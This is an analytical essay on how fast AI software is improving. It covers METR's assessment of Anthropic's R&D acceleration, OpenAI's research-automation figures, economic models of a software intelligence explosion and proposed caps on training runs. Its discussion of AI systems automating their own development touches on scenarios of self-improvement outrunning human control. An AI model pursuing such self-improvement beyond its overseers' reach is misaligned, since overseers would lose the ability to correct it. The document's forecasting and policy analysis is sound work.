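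Those figures came from published results rather than new experiments, and each applies to the kind of task the technique was designed for. Multiplying them would probably overstate their combined gain, as Gundlach and colleagues found with changes to the Transformer. Several of the techniques also use more compute each time the model answers a question, and the comparison of training compute doesn't count that extra compute.

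Reasoning models came after that review. In 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training improved scores on some benchmarks as much as a roughly tenfold increase in pre-training compute would. Ho and colleagues had estimated a similar gain, 9.6-fold, for the Transformer, but they measured loss on a fixed text rather than benchmark scores. Reasoning models also write much longer answers, so part of the gain requires extra compute every time someone uses the model.

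A gain of this size helps explain why GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. OpenAI has not published the compute figure for either model. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI argued that, at the time, extra compute improved models more in post-training than in pre-training. OpenAI could therefore get a better model by applying more reinforcement learning to a smaller base. Doing the same with a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments, training tasks and time, while competitors were releasing new models. Epoch AI expected the training compute of OpenAI's later models to rise again.

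GPT-5 scores 0.56 units above GPT-4.5 on the capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues. At the rate they estimated from the LLaMA families, producing that difference through compute alone would have taken about 28 times as much compute. OpenAI apparently trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which is strong evidence that capability can rise a long way without a larger training run. But the 28-fold figure includes gains from new training problems and longer answers, so it does not measure improvement in the learning algorithm alone.

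Part of the gain may also be temporary. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1 percent of a developer's training compute. Increasing it fiftyfold would raise the total by only about half, but another fiftyfold increase would make the total about 17 times larger. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* applies this reasoning to METR's time horizons, which it estimated were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on compute. If that is right, some of the rapid software progress of 2024 and 2025 came from quickly scaling up reinforcement learning compute from a low starting point.

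### Expert-written data and training environments

Reinforcement learning needs environments as well as compute. An environment contains a task, the tools for attempting it and a way to grade the result. A programming environment might be a copy of a real project with a known bug and tests that a correct fix would pass. In fields such as law or medicine, where a program can't easily check an answer, developers pay experts to write model answers and grading rules.

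SemiAnalysis estimates the laboratories' spending on human-written data at single-digit billions of dollars. AI systems cannot yet do much of the work of building environments for training and testing models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt, reports that OpenAI's coding agents succeeded at only 29 percent of the environment-building tasks they received.

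This spending on expert data isn't counted in a model's training compute, so the usual methods count the resulting gains as software progress. The same is true of the better pre-training text that Patel and Han tested. But web text can improve many skills at once, while developers have to buy much of their expert data anew for each skill. Rapid software progress from this source shows that developers can make up for a shortage of examples by buying more, which is almost the opposite of models learning a lot from little data.

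### The change of pace around reasoning models

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. It used four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale; METR's time horizon, on a log scale; an index of mathematics tests; and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. For each measure, the researchers compared eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date.

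They judged each curve by how well it predicted later results. They fitted it to the results up to a certain date, measured its error over the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the test. This guards against choosing a complicated curve just because it fits past results closely. They also prepared the data in four ways, and the main conclusions did not change.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, described all three best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted individual measures about as well, so the researchers could not determine a precise rate of growth.

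WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on. The three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers automatically. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace harder to detect.

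One would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning on checkable tasks caused the acceleration, and it suggests that progress on other kinds of work may have sped up less. It doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from the learning method itself, because in the same few months developers also increased the compute models use when answering and spent more on post-training. Epoch AI could not separate the effects of these changes.

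### METR's study of Anthropic

Results from released models can't show how fast a company is currently improving, because companies may use their best models internally for months before releasing them. METR looked at unreleased models in its study of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

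Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's summary of its analysis of Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for internal models, training compute figures, staff surveys, and records of changes in algorithmic and data efficiency. METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

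| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on its index | 1.9× |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7× |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2×, possibly 1.3× or 3× |

The estimate in the system card, Anthropic's published account of a model's tests, is lower because it omits newer models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. They also count against the prediction that progress would slow in 2026, at least at Anthropic. However, that prediction was about AI agents' time horizons, and it allowed for a slowdown as late as 2027.

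The figure of 1.4 for all developers weakens the case for a general doubling. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the first explanation is right, correcting the scores would raise the starting point and could change the measured acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's further cautions that the index may exaggerate real improvement because its tasks are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the period used for comparison.

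### What the compute figures rule out

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute could still have grown quickly throughout and accounted for a large share of the progress both before and after the pace picked up.

If compute growth did not speed up, software must account for the whole increase in pace, which implies very high rates of software progress. Suppose that compute had been growing fivefold a year and software efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grew fifteenfold. If each doubling of effective compute adds the same number of points to the index, effective compute would have to grow about 170-fold a year (15^1.9) for progress to be 1.9 times as fast. With compute still growing fivefold, software efficiency would have to grow about 34-fold a year. If software efficiency had instead been growing tenfold a year,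 which is Ho's best guess, it would have to grow about 340-fold.

These numbers depend on assumptions that METR does not make, and Anthropic's own compute may not have followed the industry's trend. But the numbers are so large that a general improvement in learning seems unlikely to explain them by itself. More and better training tasks in the fields the index tests could raise scores this quickly without making the model much better at learning. Longer reasoning when answering could do the same, as could a change in how strongly the index responds to compute.

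METR roughly guesses that AI assistance accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration, and describes the number as very uncertain. If the guess applies to a doubling of pace, progress without AI assistance would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR's staff heard that AI models mainly assist researchers rather than work alone. They also think other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

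AI assistance, however, contributes to progress through better algorithms and data rather than as a separate source. A researcher might use an AI assistant to test a new optimiser, clean a dataset or write a thousand training problems, and the model then improves through one of those changes. The 80 percent figure describes who or what did the research, not whether the research produced better algorithms or better data. METR saw records that would help to answer that question, but Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and exercised that right over most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

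Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His reasoning implies that Anthropic knows of specific causes that others could copy, which could be new training methods or new kinds of data.

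### How much of the acceleration AI caused

The evidence for the 80 percent figure is weaker than the evidence for the acceleration itself. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This was about double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and one person's higher output does not speed up the whole company equally.

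Past studies support that doubt. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced open-source programmers took about 20 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that programmers in such studies have greatly overestimated how much AI helps them. Anthropic's researchers reported a typical fourfold gain from Mythos, but Todd cites an estimate of 1.6-fold by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

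Better experiments have become difficult to run. METR (2026) began a new trial in August 2025 with more participants and newer tools, but found that many programmers no longer wanted to take part because they might have to work without AI. Their absence probably causes the trial to underestimate the benefit of AI. In May 2026, METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing the survey's sample size and how its questions were framed.

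Research compute is another possible cause. Companies use it for experiments, most of which never become part of a finished model, so it can grow faster even when training runs do not. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to buy more compute for testing their ideas. He uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

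software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour and research compute grow in proportion, labour accounts for 55 percent of the increase on a log scale. Multiplying this by METR's 80 percent gives 44 percent, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

In this objection, though, AI assistance creates the incentive to buy more compute. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had produced more ideas worth testing, someone could reasonably credit AI with the combined effect of its assistance and the compute. The disagreement is partly about how to divide a joint effect, as it is for inventions that become valuable only in large training runs. Still, Tadepalli's argument shows that METR's finding about training compute does not rule out compute as a cause of faster research.

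Anthropic's account of where its gains come from has changed over the year. It attributed the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, to human research rather than AI assistance. In a public report in August, it said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an unpublished version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a factor above two described as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the unpublished version.

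These statements are compatible if AI's contribution grew quickly between spring and autumn, as METR believes. But the gap between the public and private versions in August shows why outside access matters. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's July models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research, a conclusion the public figure alone would have supported less strongly.

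The study was not fully independent, even though METR is an outside group. Anthropic supplied the data, withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and decided what METR could publish. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreement within METR's team. The benchmark measurement is the best-supported finding, because METR published an interval and tried other methods. The public has to rely mainly on METR's judgement about the causes.

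### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, separates the inputs to research, such as labour, data and compute, from the research process and from its outputs, meaning improvements in models. One measure of the process is the share of tasks that coding agents completed alone. Between March and October, it rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

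The outputs show a much smaller change. ixbt reports that frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is only about 17 percent faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the period since late 2024. The comparison probably understates any acceleration, because the longer period includes the recent months, but it shows no doubling like the one at Anthropic. The two companies' results also come from different versions of the index, so the contrast may not reflect a real difference in pace.

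TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that the report measures research activity, and that more activity does not have to produce faster progress. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they give to agents, which would alter the success rate even if the agents stayed the same. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that the rise coincided with greater use of agents and more available compute. OpenAI's figures therefore leave the same uncertainty about cause that Tadepalli identifies at Anthropic.

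Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) describes interviews in which OpenAI researchers discussed where the ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea and said AI helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with important insights. Another said the main idea was his own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

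## Economic models of research effort and compute

If AI systems did most of the research that improves AI, software might keep getting better even after compute or data stopped growing. Whether progress would then speed up or fade depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Economists study this with a general model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. In it, research adds to a stock of ideas, and the size of the stock affects how hard the next idea is to find.

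### Returns to research

For AI, the stock of ideas is software efficiency, which doubles when the training compute needed for a given capability halves. Ho's Epoch AI post defines the returns to research, r, so that doubling cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is 2, for example, doubling cumulative effort makes software four times as efficient.

Human researchers can keep up a steady pace only if more of them join the field or each new idea is as easy to find as the last. AI researchers have another source of growth. If software becomes twice as efficient to run as well as to train, the same chips can run twice as many of them. The next doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one, but the research happens twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

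2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes six months.

| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 12 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| Third | 24 months | 6 months | 3.0 months |
| Fourth | 48 months | 6 months | 2.1 months |
| Total for ten doublings | about 510 years | 5 years | about 20 months |

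When r is 0.5, progress never stops, but it soon becomes too slow to matter. When r is 2, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into 20.5 months, which is impossible. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that growth can approach infinity only if the time each round of improvement takes rapidly approaches zero. Training a new model currently takes months, so an r above 1 could produce a long acceleration without coming close to the pace in the last column.

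### Estimating r from past progress

If efficiency and research effort both grow exponentially at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this approach in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They estimated that efficiency doubles about every six months. This was a compromise between an eight-month doubling time for training efficiency, which leaves out post-training, and a roughly four-month halving time for the price of running a model, which also reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They measured research effort by the number of human researchers in the field. Efficiency had probably grown faster than effort, so r is probably above 1.

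The estimate of r depends heavily on the measured rate of software progress. If research effort and efficiency both triple every year, r is 1. If efficiency instead quadruples, as Eth and Davidson's six-month doubling implies, r is about 1.3, and if it grows tenfold, Ho's best guess, r is about 2.1. Ho credits Eth and Davidson with pointing out that many published estimates of r assume efficiency triples every year, which is probably too low. But he warns that software may have improved more slowly before the recent growth of post-training, in which case a recent rate should not be compared with older figures for effort.

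Scale-dependent improvements, by contrast, lower the estimate of r. If much of the measured progress came from training ever larger Transformers, the usual calculation credits research with gains that required more compute. Forethought estimates this effect from the first version of the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months when compute grew as it actually did, but only about every 13 months with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Assuming that research effort tripled every year, using the slower rate lowers r from about 1.1 to 0.6, which changes the prediction from accelerating to fading progress. Even the 13-month figure comes mostly from one invention, the Transformer.

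After weighing both corrections, Ho considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before. He sees about a 15 percent chance that software efficiency will improve 100,000-fold in a year after AI research is automated. He also points out that the compute bottleneck may not apply to better data, so AI systems might drive rapid progress by building better training environments.

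Forethought's post argues that scale-dependence could also make an explosion more likely. If each level of compute makes a new set of improvements possible, past rates are little guide to how many remain to be found at a higher level. An explosion that began when training runs used 10³² FLOP might draw on many algorithms that do not work at 10²⁷. This is a good reason to be less confident in estimates of r based on past data, but a weaker reason to expect a high r, since the next set of improvements could just as easily be small.

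### Compute for experiments

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with experiments taking the rest. If labour can substitute for experiments, a large number of AI researchers could make progress on a fixed stock of chips by choosing their tests more carefully; otherwise, most of them would be waiting for chips.

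Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to answer this question in 2025 using changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice as much of either.

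Whitfill and colleagues cite estimates for OpenAI that put r at about 0.95 when labour and experimental compute grow together, and labour's share of the contribution at about 0.67. With experimental compute fixed, the return to labour alone would be about 0.64 (0.95 × 0.67), and each doubling of efficiency would take about 1.5 times as long as the last.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments over time. If the number of useful experiments grew in proportion to efficiency, the return would go back up to 0.95. But this works only if researchers can learn what they need from models that don't grow. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

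In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), a researcher at MIRI, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute for the experiments in the papers that introduced them. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100 chips. Nine needed almost no training because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, though testing some of them took many chips.

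But the experiments are getting bigger. Excluding the nine, the compute used for each innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval from 1.9 to 3.4. The computing power of the hardware grew about 2.1-fold a year. Both grew faster than computing power per dollar, which improved 1.3-fold a year, so the growth came from higher spending as well as cheaper computing power. If the trends continue to 2028, the typical innovation will take about 1,000 H100s and, if it needs training runs, 10²⁴ FLOP.

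Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so developers used more compute than he counted, but researchers with fewer chips would probably have used them more carefully. Counting every innovation equally is a more serious limitation. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of the compute in today's largest training runs, but most of the Transformer's estimated benefit appears only in much larger models. A major invention can therefore take little compute to discover and still need a great deal of compute to produce most of its benefit.

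### A slowdown in compute

Whitfill and colleagues forecast what would happen if compute grew more slowly, assuming that experiments limit software progress and labour does not. In the long run, their model gives

growth of software efficiency = r × growth of experimental compute

If experimental compute stopped growing, software would keep improving for a while, but at a falling rate. Halving the growth of compute would eventually halve the growth of METR's time horizon, because software progress would slow along with the growth of training compute. Including human researchers in the model makes the reduction slightly smaller, at about 45 percent.

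If OpenAI's spending on compute follows the company's own projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts that AI agents will first complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 on the existing trend. An 80 percent success rate on such tasks would come seven years later than the trend suggests. The delay is longer for harder goals because more of the progress towards them must happen after the slowdown.

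The delays are longer in a version of the model with diminishing returns to training compute, where agents that can do week-long tasks arrive seven years late instead of two. But the model assumes there will be no software intelligence explosion, so its forecast is not evidence against one. The dates are also extrapolated from the seven-month doubling time measured up to 2025, and are probably too late if the faster pace that METR saw in 2024 has continued.

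### The strength of the feedback loop

The simplest version of the model assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with a chain of measurable effects:

strength of the loop = r × a × c

Here c is how much capability rises when software becomes more efficient, and a is how much research effort rises with capability. If the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even when compute, staff and other outside inputs stay constant.

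They set r at 1, because software efficiency and the main research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. They estimate from the Epoch Capabilities Index that multiplying efficiency by e (about 2.7) raises capability by 6.5 points. The loop can then sustain itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15 percent more productive, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain, but even if accurate, that would be only 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough, though it is probably getting stronger.

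This conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. The table shows the calculation repeated with Ho's higher rate of software progress and with Greenblatt's much lower estimate of how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers. Every calculation in the table assumes that research effort triples each year.

| Software progress per year | Productivity gain from AI | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4× | 0.56 |
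| 3× | 1.6× | 0.19 |
| 10× | 4× | 1.2 |
| 10× | 1.6× | 0.40 |

Only the third row is above the threshold, and it probably overstates the strength of the loop because research inputs may recently have grown much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by AI coding tools had risen 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

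Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, estimated in September 2026 that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That is close to the second row of the table, where the loop is about five times too weak. Part of his evidence is that OpenAI's models completed only 86 percent of research tasks without help, even among tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. In July, the tasks they could complete 80 percent of the time were still only about 15 minutes long, far below the several hours measured on benchmarks. But OpenAI's later figures, through October, show much higher success rates on longer tasks, so Naam's view that there has been little progress may already be out of date.

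The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an intelligence explosion is likely. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they find that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that adding more compute and agents will lead to increasing waste and repetition, which would keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

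Patel expects the opposite because, he argues, AI research resembles mathematics, where models improved very quickly once they could practise on problems with checkable answers. He estimates that an automated researcher could do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human. With Greenblatt's weights for labour and compute, 50 times the labour and the same compute would make software progress about 8.6 times as fast (50^0.55). A jump that large would transform the field even if r were below 1, but in that case the pace would then start to fall. Patel's estimate is therefore better evidence for a burst of rapid progress than for an explosion.

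Automation could also produce a burst if AI systems are good at only some kinds of research. Suppose training involves two processes that each take half the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Training would still need 50.5 percent of the original compute, and further work on the improved process would save almost no more. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making code run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

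*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar threshold to show that progress can be fast without being self-amplifying, and that a self-improvement loop can become self-amplifying before progress visibly accelerates. The faster pace METR measured at Anthropic is therefore consistent with a loop on either side of the threshold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes a more limited claim than an explosion with fixed hardware. It says current trends point to AI that can build its own successor, but only "given enough compute".

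The calculation also leaves out the revenue from better models, which pays for more chips and data to improve the next ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect this cycle to be slower than the research loop. But it could sustain an acceleration even if software research alone could not, because compute would no longer be fixed.

### Data as the tighter limit

Some sceptics think AI researchers would run short of data before chips. Tom Reed argues in an article for Transformer that research depends on skills for which little training data exists, such as choosing experiments, coordinating large projects and running huge computing clusters. Much of that knowledge is in people's heads, and some depends on studies nobody has done. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, it would take months to collect enough recordings and longer to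 learn how to use them.

Companies that sell training environments describe a similar shortage. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for leading AI developers. To teach models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text, his company needs specialists in attacking AI systems, but there are few good ones to hire. He says trying to expand too quickly would "just produce slop".

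Davidson replies that developers can make data most easily for AI research, because programs can check much of the work and developers already employ the experts. He expects a more efficient learning algorithm, and if it carried over to other fields, each new field would need only a small amount of human data. He also expects developers' spending on data to help.

Cunningham and colleagues take a position between the two. They think filtering pre-training text gives a one-time boost, while AI systems might eventually produce much of the data for post-training. They also cite Ho and colleagues' finding that most software progress came from using data more efficiently, which would make a shortage of data less of a problem. But Ho and colleagues did not trust that result, so it is little reason to worry less about a shortage.

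If AI systems can create their own practice problems only where answers are easy to check, they could improve quickly at programming and mathematics but slowly at medicine or management. Whether this would stop the research loop depends on how much of AI research resembles programming. OpenAI's agents still fail at most environment-building tasks, so they cannot yet produce such practice problems without a lot of human help.

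### Caps on training runs

Some proposals for slowing AI development would cap the size of training runs. Such a cap weakens as software improves, because developers can build more capable models with the same compute. One proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, less than twice what Chinchilla used. It assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run at the limit after five years would be equivalent to one of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP with today's software, roughly half the size of the largest current runs. The treaty would therefore also ban research on better algorithms, which it describes as controversial.

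According to Forethought's post, the case for such a ban is weaker if most improvements depend on scale. If half of that progress, on a log scale, came from larger training runs that the cap would prevent, a run at the limit would be equivalent to only about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP after five years. The cap would still weaken, but much more slowly.

The same reasoning counts against plans that let compute grow while trying to slow algorithmic progress. One such plan, *AI 2040*, would raise the largest training runs from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035. As runs grow, scale-dependent improvements become more valuable and easier to notice, even when crudely implemented. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would outperform an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly miss it.

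Limits on research compute seem less promising than limits on the final training run. Barnett concludes that even very strict limits would have prevented only about half of the innovations he studied. He also concludes that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic research in rival countries, though those countries might still lack the compute to benefit fully from scale-dependent discoveries.

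A cap on training runs would do less to prevent gains from data filtering or distillation, which work well in small runs. If software progress became self-sustaining, limits based on compute would soon be out of date. Eth and Davidson therefore recommend monitoring AI companies' research progress and testing the most powerful models they use internally.
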